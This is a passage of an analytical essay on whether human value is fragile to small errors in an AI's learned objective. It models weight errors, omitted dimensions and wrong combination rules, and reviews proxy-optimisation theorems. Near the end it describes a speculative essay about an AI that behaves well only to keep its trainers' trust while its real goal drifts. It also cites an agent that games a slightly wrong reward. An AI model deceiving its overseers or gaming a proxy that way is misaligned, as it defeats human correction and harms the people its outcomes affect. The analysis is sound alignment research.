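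An error can also look slight because the AI agrees with people about nearly all the cases in its data. Most human lives contain some joy, knowledge and novelty. Choices among such lives show how much of one people would trade for a little more of another, but they show much less about whether a life could do without one of them entirely. An AI might therefore match almost all the data and still make the combination error of treating joy as a full substitute for novelty.

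If "slight" means that every dimension is present with nearly the right meaning and weight, step 4 assumes nothing about how the dimensions combine. But step 4 is then a strong claim about what training produces, and the faces are the main evidence for it.

Whether step 5 needs such an assumption depends on the error. In Grace's example, an AI has a slightly different concept of justice. When it optimises for that concept, it may produce a great deal of something that people would not recognise as justice, just as the aliens who count each new pixel shade as a new game produce no real novelty. The future loses one modest term if value is a sum that includes justice, but it loses all its value if justice is essential. For this kind of error, step 5 does depend on how the dimensions combine.

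An AI whose values are wrong only in their weights may do little harm. If it gives every dimension of value nearly the right weight, it will usually produce some of each, and even perfect complements, like left and right shoes, lose little value when one falls slightly short. The exception is an AI that treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes, because it would put everything into the one it rated highest, however small the margin. Its main mistake would then be how it combines the dimensions. If it combines them correctly and only the weights are wrong, one can calculate the loss.

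## What slightly wrong weights cost

Jenner and Treutlein's bound covers weight errors like any other error in the learned value. If the learned value V never differs from the true value U by more than ε, an optimiser of V loses at most 2ε. This holds whether value is a sum, a product or a minimum, so the bound does not assume that value is additively separable. But the gap between V and U has to stay that small on every reachable outcome, and a small average gap is not enough. Suppose the best future is worth 1, and V is within 0.001 of U on a million reachable futures. On one more reachable future, which is worth nothing, V is 1.1. The average gap is still at most about 0.001, but the optimiser picks the worthless future. A more capable optimiser can reach more outcomes, so the largest gap may grow with capability even if V never changes. Whether training can keep the gap small everywhere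 is an empirical question.

The bound describes the worst case. The actual loss can be far smaller, but it can also come close to the bound. Suppose the right weights for joy, knowledge and novelty are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an AI learns 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, a fairly large error that puts knowledge ahead of joy. If value is the weighted sum 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ and the budget is one unit, the right and learned functions never differ by more than 0.11, so the bound allows a loss of 0.22. The AI spends the whole budget on knowledge, which is worth 0.3, when joy would have been worth 0.5, so the actual loss is 0.20.

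If value is a product of powers instead, the two functions differ by up to 0.18, depending on how the budget is divided. The bound then allows a loss of up to 0.35, but the actual loss is 0.03.

### Why most of the error cancels

In the constant-elasticity family, an optimiser with the right values gives each dimension a share of resources equal to its weight w. An AI that has learned the weights w′ follows the same rule, so it gives each dimension w′. Let e be the proportional error, (w′ − w)/w. In the example, e is −22% for joy, +37% for knowledge and zero for novelty. Each ratio x/w in the utility function is then 1 + e, and for small errors

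(1 + e)^r ≈ 1 + re + ½r(r − 1)e²

The utility function multiplies each of these terms by its weight w and adds them up. The terms in re then cancel, because both sets of weights add up to 1 and whatever one dimension gains the others lose. Only the squared terms remain. Taking the root 1/r, and using the fact that r − 1 = −1/s, gives

loss ≈ (1/2s) × ((w₁′ − w₁)²/w₁ + (w₂′ − w₂)²/w₂ + (w₃′ − w₃)²/w₃)

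The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the errors in the weights, so halving every error cuts the loss to about a quarter. At the best division of the budget, a little more spending adds the same value in every dimension, so moving a little from one dimension to another loses almost no value.

The elasticity s is in the denominator, so weight errors cause larger losses for complements. Lowering s from 2 to 0.5 multiplies the loss by about four, but a small loss usually stays small.

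At an elasticity of 1, the AI achieves a share of the best possible value exactly equal to exp(−KL(w, w′)). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is the sum of each right weight w times the natural logarithm of w/w′. In the example it is 0.0305, which gives a loss of 3.0%, compared with 3.2% from the approximate formula.

At any elasticity, the loss is also no larger than the shortfall in the dimension that fares worst. If that dimension gets 22% less than it should, the loss is at most 22%. This is because the utility function is a kind of average of the ratios x/w, so it can't be lower than the lowest ratio. Perfect complements reach this limit because only the lowest ratio counts. Their loss is first-order in the error, so halving the error only halves the loss.

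For the same proportional errors in the weights, the loss does not depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose an AI gets every weight wrong by 20%, too high for half of the total weight and too low for the other half. Whether human values have three dimensions or a hundred, the loss is 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 1, 4% at 0.5 and 20% for perfect complements.

### Betting on the wrong horse

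The same mathematics appears in the theory of gambling. In *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019) consider a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race. She maximises a type of average of her possible payoffs, and a parameter β sets how much she minds risk. This average becomes a constant-elasticity utility function if we replace the horses with dimensions of value and the bets with resources, and set β to 1 − 1/s.

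The odds determine how much she loses from a wrong estimate. Suppose first that they are fair, so a horse with a one in five chance of winning pays five times the stake. For any β below 1, she does best to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, as the right optimiser spends in proportion to the weights. Bleuler and colleagues give the exact loss from betting in other proportions as a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

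Now suppose every horse pays the same odds. A gambler who cares only about her average return bets everything on the favourite. A gambler who cares only about the worst case bets the same amount on every horse, so she doesn't need to know the probabilities. Misjudging which horse is the favourite is therefore very expensive for the first gambler but doesn't affect the second.

The case of equal odds corresponds to the textbook version of the utility function, in which 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are coefficients instead of budget shares. An AI could be slightly wrong about either the coefficients or the shares. The figures below are resource-equivalent losses calculated from these formulas, not published results. The correct values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 throughout.

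| Elasticity s | Learned shares 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | Learned shares 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 | Learned coefficients 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 1 (product of powers) | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Infinite (plain sum) | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Errors in budget shares do the most harm when the dimensions are complements. When the dimensions are substitutes, errors in coefficients are most harmful, because the best share for a dimension varies roughly with its coefficient raised to the power s, the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 10, a 1% error in a coefficient can cause an error of nearly 10% in the share.

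So for this kind of error, a purely additive value with unequal coefficients can be the least tolerant case, and it is also the least predictable. If the AI learns coefficients of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, joy is still the highest and the weighted sum loses nothing. Moving just under 0.10 from joy to knowledge also loses nothing, but moving just over 0.10 loses 40%, because the AI switches from joy to knowledge. Complementarity makes a missing dimension fatal, but it prevents such a jump here because the AI always puts some resources into every dimension.

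Critics of the fragility thesis may weaken their case if they defend tolerance of weight errors by saying that value is just a sum. People's behaviour also gives some reason to doubt the simplest version of that claim. Someone whose utility function was a weighted sum, and who could trade joy for knowledge at a fixed rate, would pursue only one of them. Most people pursue several things, which suggests either that they don't value them as a plain sum or that getting more of the same thing becomes harder and harder.

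### When the weights matter in ordinary decisions

Decision analysts argued about a similar question in the 1970s. They helped people choose between options by scoring each one on several attributes, multiplying the scores by weights and adding them up. Several studies had concluded that the weights hardly matter. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) traces this view to a 1938 proof by Wilks and quotes a later defender, Wainer, who wrote that "it don't make no nevermind" which weights people use. If two attributes are uncorrelated and one deserves three times the weight of the other, scores that use equal weights still correlate at 0.89 with the right scores.

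Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found that this result depends on the attributes not being negatively correlated. McClelland argued that in real decisions they almost always are. An admissions committee can easily decide on a student with excellent grades and test scores. The hard choices are among options that are better in one respect and worse in another, since options that are worse in every respect are ruled out. The result about correlations concerns how well the wrong weights score all the options, but a decision-maker only needs to find the best one.

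McClelland then calculated how much value a wrong choice loses. He assumed the best available options lie on a curve where more of one attribute means less of the other, and varied how sharply the curve bends. On a quarter circle, with right weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option scores 0.95 on the first attribute and 0.32 on the second, for a weighted total of 0.79. Equal weights lead to choosing an option that scores 0.71 on each attribute, for a total of 0.71, which is 90% of the maximum. Reversing the weights loses 40% of the maximum.

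The loss depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If it bulges so far outwards that one option is nearly the best on both attributes, equal weights never lose more than about 8%. If it is nearly straight, equal weights lose 11% when the correct weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and up to 47% for other correct weights. It is then essential to know which attribute matters more. With that knowledge, even putting all the weight on the more important attribute loses less than 10%.

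Real choices often involve only a few options, so a small error in the weights can make the choice jump from one option to another even when the options don't lie on a straight line. McClelland describes a study in which experts rated 80 kinds of ammunition for the Denver police on how well they stopped an attacker and how rarely they killed. Only three of the 80 could come out best under any weights. Someone who used a weight of 0.6 for stopping power when their right weight was 0.4 would get 64% of the maximum. Newman's example was a car club's scheme for rating 24 cars on 11 attributes. Equal weights picked a car worth 59 points by the club's own weights, when the best was worth 68. Ranking the attributes by importance and using the ranks as weights picked the best car.

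Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example also has a quarter-circle constraint, where the squares of the levels have a fixed total. Under that constraint, a weighted sum behaves as if its dimensions had an elasticity of 2. An AI with the coefficients 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20 would then lose 6.4% in resources, not 40%. A purely additive value can therefore tolerate weight errors if each further unit of the same thing takes more resources than the last. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives another curved constraint, on happiness and beauty, and distinguishes a proxy that ignores the weights from one that ignores a feature. If happiness matters 1.5 times as much as beauty, an optimiser that weights them equally still gets 99% of the best score under this constraint.

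The trade-off curve probably would not stay round for an AI with a whole galaxy to fill. A second laboratory on Earth competes with the first for the same few good scientists, but the AI could make a second star system a copy of the first. On the linear views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, the best future repeats whichever arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources. The trade-off between two kinds of arrangement is then a straight line, and a slight error in comparing them can send all the resources to the wrong one. The loss depends on how much worse that one is. If the AI's estimate of each arrangement's value is never off by more than 1% of the best arrangement's value, the 2ε bound limits the loss to 2%.

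The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* makes the same distinction for a robot that is unsure which of two goals is right. One goal rewards each turn spent in a square on the left, and the other rewards each turn in a square on the right. If the robot finds the left-hand goal slightly more probable, its best policy is to stay on the left forever. The post defends this policy on the grounds that the robot gets no reward while crossing between the squares, so even someone who cared only about the right-hand square would want it to commit to one, if they didn't know which goal it would find more probable. But if the rewards diminish even mildly with each turn spent in a square, the best policy is to keep visiting both. The post suggests that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the models they use to think about the problem often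 don't.

An optimiser with uncertain weights can also hedge. Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, looks for the decision that guarantees the largest share of the maximum weighted sum when the weights are unknown. Weber shows that if each of a decision's scores is expressed as a fraction of the best possible score on that criterion, the guaranteed share is the lowest of these fractions. In the recommender example, the even split gives each attribute 5 out of a possible 10, so it guarantees half of the maximum under any weights. On a straight-line budget with three dimensions, the guarantee is only a third.

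### Nearly best choices in economics

A slightly wrong choice can cost very little. According to the theory of permanent income, people should base their spending on what they expect to earn in the long run, not on this month's pay. In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, Cochrane (1989) calculated that consumers who instead spent whatever they earned in each period would typically lose from less than 10 cents to a dollar per quarter, in the settings that popular tests of the theory used.

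Cochrane concluded that economists should not reject a theory because people depart from it in ways that cost them almost nothing. He proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial costs as an "economic standard error" around a theory's predictions. Such small losses also make it harder to infer people's values from their behaviour. If people would lose only 0.5% by acting on weights of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22 when their real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, many won't bother to act on exactly the right weights, and their choices will reveal their real weights only roughly.

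For an AI that learns from those choices, the same flatness makes the error hard to detect and limits its harm. The harm stays small only while the AI chooses among similar outcomes with similar trade-offs. For example, one could not tell from Mikki's budget in Boulder how far she would cut back on skiing in Georgetown.

Researchers who build statistical models call this flatness the "flat maximum", and many regarded it as a curse because it stops them from telling which model is best. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it is useful because, when several scoring systems perform about equally well, a company can choose the one that is easiest to build and use.

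The cancellation also depends on having the right rule of combination. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (2025) compares two ways of making decisions from data with a model of the wrong form. One fits the model to the data as well as possible and then picks the best decision according to the model. The other sets the model's parameters by how good the resulting decisions are. Both suffer a loss that more data can't remove, because the model is wrong. The second method's additional loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The first method's generally shrinks only with the square root, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth instead of a hundredth. Small errors in the parameters cancel around the best decision, but a fitted model of the wrong form leads to a different decision, around which they don't cancel.

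### Which errors are small

Whether an error counts as small depends on how one measures distance, and this was the main objection to Grace's 2019 essay on fragility. Grace doubted that even a slight gap between a description of values and what is truly good would mean losing everything. A commenter replied that nobody knows what "distance" means here. Two futures that are close by a neural network's measure may be very different to people. Value could therefore be fragile to errors that are small by the network's measure, even if it is robust to errors that are small by human standards, and many mathematically simple measures do make it fragile.

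Another commenter answered that machine learning seems good at learning measures of distance. Hand-written rules for recognising objects would be fragile too, but trained networks recognise them well. The critic replied that networks learn whatever helps them predict, which may not match human judgements of similarity, and that nobody could check whether it did. They eventually found that they were asking different questions. The commenter was predicting what would probably happen, while the critic thought a system nobody could verify was no use for safety.

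The weight calculations show how much the choice of error measure matters. Moving 0.11 from joy to knowledge causes a loss of anywhere from nothing to 40%, depending on what the numbers stand for and how the dimensions combine. For a product of powers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the appropriate measure because it determines the loss exactly. By that measure, a learned weight of zero is infinitely far from any positive right weight, however small, even though the error is tiny when measured by the number of correct entries.

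A later review of Grace's essay argued that the debate had also overlooked that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much the worth of the final outcome changes when one part of a system changes by a given amount and everything else stays fixed. On this view, changing a perfect optimiser's utility function is different from changing how a system learns. Two people could agree completely about how human values combine and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a single AI to take over suddenly and the other expects many systems to gain influence gradually, under laws and human correction. The review also pointed out that Yudkowsky's original claim is about whatever steers the future, which need not be an AI.

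The commenter who had raised the problem of distance preferred to leave out the AI's behaviour and ask which outcomes are reachable, and whether the best reachable outcome by the learned values is nearly the best by the right ones. The commenter sketched a toy model that starts at the best outcome and uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure how sharply value falls in each direction. Errors do little harm if the reachable outcomes differ from the best one only in directions where value is nearly flat. If they also differ in directions where value falls steeply, an error that pushes the AI that way does a lot of harm.

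In the constant-elasticity family, the steepness in each dimension is 1/(s × w), where s is the elasticity and w is the dimension's weight. At an elasticity of 1, the steepness is 2 for joy, 3.3 for knowledge and 5 for novelty, so misallocating a given amount of resources does the most harm in the dimension with the smallest weight. The commenter admitted that the toy model had a very long list of problems. One weakness is that it describes only outcomes close to the best one.

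MIRI's aliens, who are much less prone to boredom than humans, make a weight error too large to lie in that neighbourhood. The exact formulas give the size of error that would lose half the value if the right weight for novelty is 0.2 and the other weights keep their true proportions. With a product of powers, the aliens' weight for novelty would have to be about 77 times too small. At an elasticity of 0.5, about 7 times too small would be enough, and with perfect complements, a factor of two would be enough. At an elasticity of 2, the loss never reaches half, even if the aliens give novelty no weight at all.

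The approximate formula can greatly underestimate the loss when a weight reaches zero. At an elasticity of 1, if the right weight for some dimension is 0.01 and the AI learns zero, the formula gives a loss of about half a percent, but the actual loss is 100%.

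## What a missing dimension or a wrong rule of combination costs

The exact loss from an omission is easy to derive. Suppose an AI leaves out a dimension whose right weight is w and divides the budget among the others in their true proportions. Each remaining dimension then gets 1/(1 − w) times its proper share, and the missing one gets nothing. If the elasticity of substitution s is above 1, the missing dimension simply adds zero to the sum inside the utility function. The other terms have a total weight of 1 − w, so

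U = ((1 − w) × (1/(1 − w))^r)^(1/r) = (1 − w)^(1/(s − 1))

At an elasticity of 1 or below, the missing dimension is essential, so U is zero. The table gives the share of the best possible value that remains. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not published results.

| Elasticity s | Missing dimension has weight 0.2 | Missing dimension has weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99.9% |
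| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 1.25 | 41% | 96% |
| 1.1 | 11% | 90% |
| 1.01 | less than a billionth | 37% |
| 1 or below | 0% | 0% |

At an elasticity of 2, leaving out a dimension loses a share of the value equal to its weight. An AI that learned 99 of a hundred equally important values would bring about 99% of the best future, consistent with the tolerance argument. The loss grows quickly as the elasticity approaches 1, at a rate that depends on the weight. Leaving out novelty, with a weight of 0.2, loses half the value once the elasticity falls to about 1.32. Omitting a dimension with a weight of 0.01 does as much harm only once the elasticity falls to about 1.015, where the dimension is almost essential. Only the total weight left out matters, so twenty omissions of 0.01 each lose as much as one of 0.2.

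Using a single elasticity for every pair of dimensions is a strong simplification. Suppose that knowledge and novelty can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of 2, while joy combines with that pair as a product. The weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An AI whose values omit novelty then keeps 75% of the value, because extra knowledge makes up for some of the loss, but an AI whose values omit joy keeps nothing. Values with this structure fit Yudkowsky's remark that not every blow would shatter all value. They also mean that one example of a fatal omission is little evidence that omitting another dimension would be fatal.

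### Sums with essential dimensions

Leaving out a dimension can destroy all value even when value is additive, because a sum of separate terms can have essential dimensions. At each elasticity, U ranks futures in the same order as a sum of separate terms, which are −w²/x at an elasticity of 0.5, w × log x at 1, and √(wx) at 2. Leaving out novelty destroys all the value in the first two cases and a fifth of it in the third.

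The square root can't fall below zero, so a lack of novelty can at worst remove novelty's own contribution. The terms in the other two sums have no floor. To answer the fragility thesis, a critic who says that value is a sum must therefore also say that each term has a floor, and that this floor isn't very low compared with what the other terms can add.

### How an incomplete objective drives the total down

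Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalized the worry about omissions. They first proved that every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. That minimum might be tolerable, but their second result gives the conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

Each attribute has a floor, and all the attributes share one limit. Raising any attribute uses up more of the limit, so cutting one leaves more room for the others. The human's utility must also satisfy a condition called compactness. For any utility level u, the set of states that are within the limit and worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be bounded, so going far enough in any direction either breaks the limit or reaches states worth less than u. Given these conditions, for any u, however low, there is a floor so low that if an attribute missing from the robot's objective can fall that far, the robot ends in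 a state worth u or less.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those worth at least u, which exists by compactness. Slightly reducing an attribute missing from the proxy frees resources to increase one that the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than every state worth at least u, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually leave all of those states permanently.

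In an example from Neth, true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot told only about happiness pushes x up to 4.25 and y down to its floor of 0, and the total falls to 4.25. If the floor were −10 instead, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the total would be about −5.7. With a floor of −100, the total would be about −96. Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 makes the robot give up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, because its objective doesn't include beauty.

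The true utility here is a plain sum, x + y, but additivity offers no protection because the sum is equivalent to a product of resources. If 2^x is the amount spent on happiness and 2^y the amount spent on beauty, from a budget of 20, then x + y is the base-2 logarithm of the two amounts multiplied together, so both are essential. The floor of 0 on y means that beauty always gets at least 1 of the 20 units. The robot's loss is equivalent to losing about 56% of the budget with that floor and about 99% with a floor of −10.

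Neth makes two objections to the theorem, and this translation helps with both. The first is that the theorem does not prove that optimising a proxy makes things worse, because the floor may not be low enough. Someone who starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 4, is better off after the robot has finished, but someone who starts with 3 of each is worse off. The floor matters just as much when we describe value as a product. If the AI ignores novelty but 1% of resources go to it anyway, perhaps as a side effect, about 65% of the value remains at an elasticity of 1, but only about 22% at an elasticity of 0.5.

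The second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, if utility is happiness resources times beauty resources, it can't fall below zero, so compactness fails. The logarithm of that product satisfies compactness, yet it ranks every state the same way. As the product approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, but the harm measured in resources is the same on both scales.

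### What the theorem needs from additivity

One of the paper's peer reviewers wrote that many of its results seemed to hold only for additively separable functions, which the reviewer considered a very strong assumption. The reviewer suspected that the results might be distorted versions of simpler ones about plain weighted sums, and suggested using a linear utility and a curved constraint throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the assumption is strong but replied that only one proposition needs it, and that the two theorems do not.

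That proposition gives a convenient way to check for compactness. It requires that utility and the limit are both sums of separate terms, that each unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the limit, and that the utility gained per unit of the limit used never rises as an attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero. So in this model additive separability helps to guarantee the disaster. The suspicion about distorted versions is also partly justified, since Neth's sum and the product of resources represent the same preferences on two scales.

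Their published example, the content recommender, uses a plain sum, and its result is much milder than the theorem's. A robot that optimises only revenue and engagement quality sets each to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and community well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1 instead of 20. An optimiser with the right values could reach 14.1 with half of the limit, so the resource-equivalent loss is 50%. The omission formula gives the same answer for a missing weight of 0.5 at an elasticity of 2. Pushing well-being below zero would not free any resources, because the limit is on the sum of squares, so negative levels use resources too. In the paper's simulation, the system still ends up worse than it began, because it starts with high diversity and well-being.

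Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every missing attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. Another reviewer objected that this can be undesirable in a changing world. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back. The second remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and if people know which attributes matter most.

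### Later versions of the result

Several newer papers look for the smallest mistake in a reward that is enough to cause serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an AI whose reward gives slight credit to something people want only as a step towards a goal, as if it valued money a little for its own sake. In its example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get there again. If the learned reward gives M/20 at the intermediate step and is right everywhere else, the agent stays at that step permanently and never reaches the goal, because a small reward at every moment adds up to more than a large one now and then.

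Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong goal about outcomes provably ends in catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that this can happen without an AI deceiving anyone, because optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough. It asks whether an AI that does well on the requirements it saw in training will also do well on the ones it never saw, which would make omissions less worrying.

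Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a stronger result that covers errors of any kind. They assume that training makes an AI's values nearly match human values on all but a tiny fraction of possible worlds. However tiny the fraction, some learned value function meets this condition and still leads a powerful enough optimiser to the worst possible world. They construct one by adding a thin spike at that world, so that the AI rates it highest. The example of a million futures with one bad exception, from the discussion of weight errors, works the same way. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such functions exist. They add that their example is not particularly natural and that they cannot say how likely training is to produce such a function.

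### The right weights under the wrong rule

An AI can learn every dimension of value and every weight correctly and still combine them wrongly. Suppose the true value of a future is x₁^0.5 · x₂^0.3 · x₃^0.2, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of joy, knowledge and novelty. The AI has learned these weights, but it adds, so its objective is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃. A unit of resources always adds 0.5 to this objective if used for joy, 0.3 if used for knowledge and 0.2 if used for novelty, so the AI puts everything into joy. The true value of that future is zero, because it contains no knowledge or novelty. The AI does value both, and would take more of either if that used no resources.

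If the AI adds square roots instead, with the objective 0.5√x₁ + 0.3√x₂ + 0.2√x₃, each further unit of joy scores less than the last. It spends 65.8% of the budget on joy, 23.7% on knowledge and 10.5% on novelty, and the loss is about 6%. Both objectives are sums with the right weights, and almost all the difference between a slight loss and a total one comes from whether the terms have diminishing returns.

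The harm also depends on whether the AI has learned the right budget shares or only the right coefficients. If it has learned the shares, a wrong but finite elasticity does no harm until prices change, because the AI still divides the budget correctly. An assistant that managed Mikki's budget and assumed an elasticity of 1 would match her choices in Boulder. In Georgetown, where skiing costs ten times as much, it would keep spending 60% of her income on skiing when she wants to spend 30%, a loss equivalent to about 12% of her income.

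An AI that transforms technology could change relative costs far more than a move between two towns. In the next table, the true elasticity is 0.5, so joy, knowledge and novelty are complements, and the AI has exactly the right budget shares. The table gives the true value of the future the AI chooses when joy becomes cheaper to produce, with 1 as the value before any change. These are again calculations from the formulas.

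| Elasticity the AI assumes | Joy costs the same | Joy is 10 times cheaper | Joy is 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.004 |

An AI that assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2 puts 99.9% of its budget into joy when new technology lets it produce joy with a thousandth of the resources. That leaves 0.1% for knowledge and novelty together. The technology should nearly quadruple the value of the future, but the AI's response destroys almost all of that value. Nobody could have detected the error beforehand from how the AI divided the original budget.

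In the middle row, where joy is a thousand times cheaper, assuming an elasticity of 1 loses 47% compared with the best choice but still makes the future twice as good as before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theory usually blurs the distinction between falling short of the optimum and doing harm, because it compares everything with the optimum. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is the value of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. An outcome is harmful only if it is below the baseline, and how catastrophic it is depends on how far it has fallen towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline is 1 and the orthogonal value is close to 0, the AI in the middle row is beneficial and the one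 in the bottom row is about as catastrophic as it could be.

The resource-equivalent loss does not separate these cases well, because a loss of 47% can mean a missed opportunity or real destruction. For changes that let something be produced with fewer resources, the dividing line in this family is again an elasticity of 1, this time in the AI's own values. If joy starts to take fewer resources to produce, an AI that assumes an elasticity of 1 or less never responds by taking resources away from knowledge and novelty, so no one is worse off than before, even if the AI is wrong about how the dimensions combine.

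Cross and colleagues give a general result on combination errors, which addresses a gap that Neth had pointed out in the earlier model. They call a learned value function a tradeoff proxy if it rises with every attribute that people care about but may trade them off differently than people do. An AI that optimises such a proxy always ends up somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that for each point on this frontier, some tradeoff proxy leads an optimiser there, so the worst outcome a tradeoff proxy can produce is exactly as bad as the worst point on the frontier. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy has it serve as many meals as the budget allows, with satisfaction at its lowest.

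The harm depends on whether satisfaction is essential, meaning that human value is zero without it. Cross and colleagues assume that human value always rises when any attribute does. This rules out a product of powers, in which more meals add nothing when satisfaction is zero. Under their assumption, a frontier point is always better than a state with less of everything, and an AI with a tradeoff proxy can reach the worst state only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape. With a product, a restaurant that serves a thousand meals nobody likes has the same value as one that never opens. The half of their proof that constructs the bad proxy uses only the continuity of human value, so it also applies to products.

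The theorem also allows any increasing function, including very strange ones, and does not show which of them a training process would favour.

### Why an AI might simply add things up

One reason to assume additivity is convenience. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains in its section on factored utility that an additive function makes it much easier to find out what someone wants. With three dimensions at ten levels each, a full description of someone's preferences needs 1,000 values, one for each combination, but thirty are enough if the dimensions contribute independently. With ten dimensions, the full description needs ten billion values and the additive one needs a hundred. Anyone who writes an objective by hand, or designs a questionnaire to learn one, therefore has a strong incentive to assume additivity whether or not it is true.

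A blog essay on why advanced AIs might come to want things that mean nothing to people gives a different reason, which applies even if nobody chooses the objective. The essay starts from the idea that intelligent systems compress information, storing patterns instead of every detail, so their representations of the world become simpler. If the same pressure acts on their goals, those should become simpler too. The essay argues that the simplest goals are ones a system can evaluate piece by piece and then add up, without considering how the pieces interact. If such a goal also covers a vast region of space, the result is an AI that fills the universe with copies of some small pattern.

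Training would normally counteract such a change, since an AI that acted on the simpler goal would be marked down. But the essay considers an AI that behaves well only to keep its trainers' trust. Its behaviour depends very little on its real goal, so the goal could become simpler without any visible change. The essay compares this with some utilitarian philosophers, who begin with a long list of things that make a life go well and end by counting only pleasure. The comparison concerns omission as well as addition, because simplifying a goal can remove dimensions from the list. The essay calls its arguments about simplicity vague and speculative.

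Commenters disputed several steps of the argument. One pointed out that smarter creatures also represent more things, so a dog has more complex goals than a single-celled organism, and a person has more complex goals than a dog. Others argued that compressing beliefs about the world is no reason to compress goals, since more accurate beliefs need not change what one wants. The essay's author answered that minds may not separate beliefs and goals cleanly.

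The most useful correction for the question of fragility came from a commenter on the essay, which had suggested that a risk-averse agent's goal might not be a sum over possible worlds. The commenter noted that it still can be. If an agent values an amount x at √x and maximises its average score, its goal is the sum of probability times √x over the worlds. The agent's risk aversion comes from the curvature of the terms, which still add.

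Even if AIs do drift towards goals that they can evaluate piece by piece, the dimensions of value could enter those goals as x, √x or log x. With the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a true value that is a product, a sum of x terms loses everything, a sum of √x terms loses 6%, and a sum of log x terms loses nothing, because it is the true value on a logarithmic scale. The argument for fragility therefore also depends on straight terms being simpler than curved ones. That is plausible, since a straight line has fewer parameters, but the essay argues only for decomposability in general.

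Goals that add up over space can also leave out some values entirely. If a system has to evaluate each volume a few atoms wide on its own, it can't care about freedom, justice or anything else that depends on larger structures. One commenter doubted that the volumes have to be so small. Image-recognition networks also process a picture patch by patch, but their later layers respond to things as large and complicated as a dog.

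## What AI-generated faces show about learned values

An AI whose values omit an essential dimension can bring about a worthless future, so it matters a great deal whether training tends to leave dimensions out. Grace argues that it doesn't, since image generators almost never produce faces without noses. Her critics accept this but question whether producing a realistic face has much in common with pursuing a goal.

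### Making a face and scoring a face

The faces Grace used as examples came from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows artificial portraits. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent, into a picture. The discriminator scores how real a picture looks, whether it is a real photograph or the generator's output. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to get higher scores. After training, the website needs only the generator, which makes a new face from each new latent.

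Most newer image generators are diffusion models. During training, a computer adds random noise to photographs, and a network learns to identify the noise in each picture. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Both kinds of generator draw samples, and their training pushes them to produce each sort of face about as often as it appears in the photographs. If one photograph in ten shows someone with glasses, about one generated face in ten should have them.

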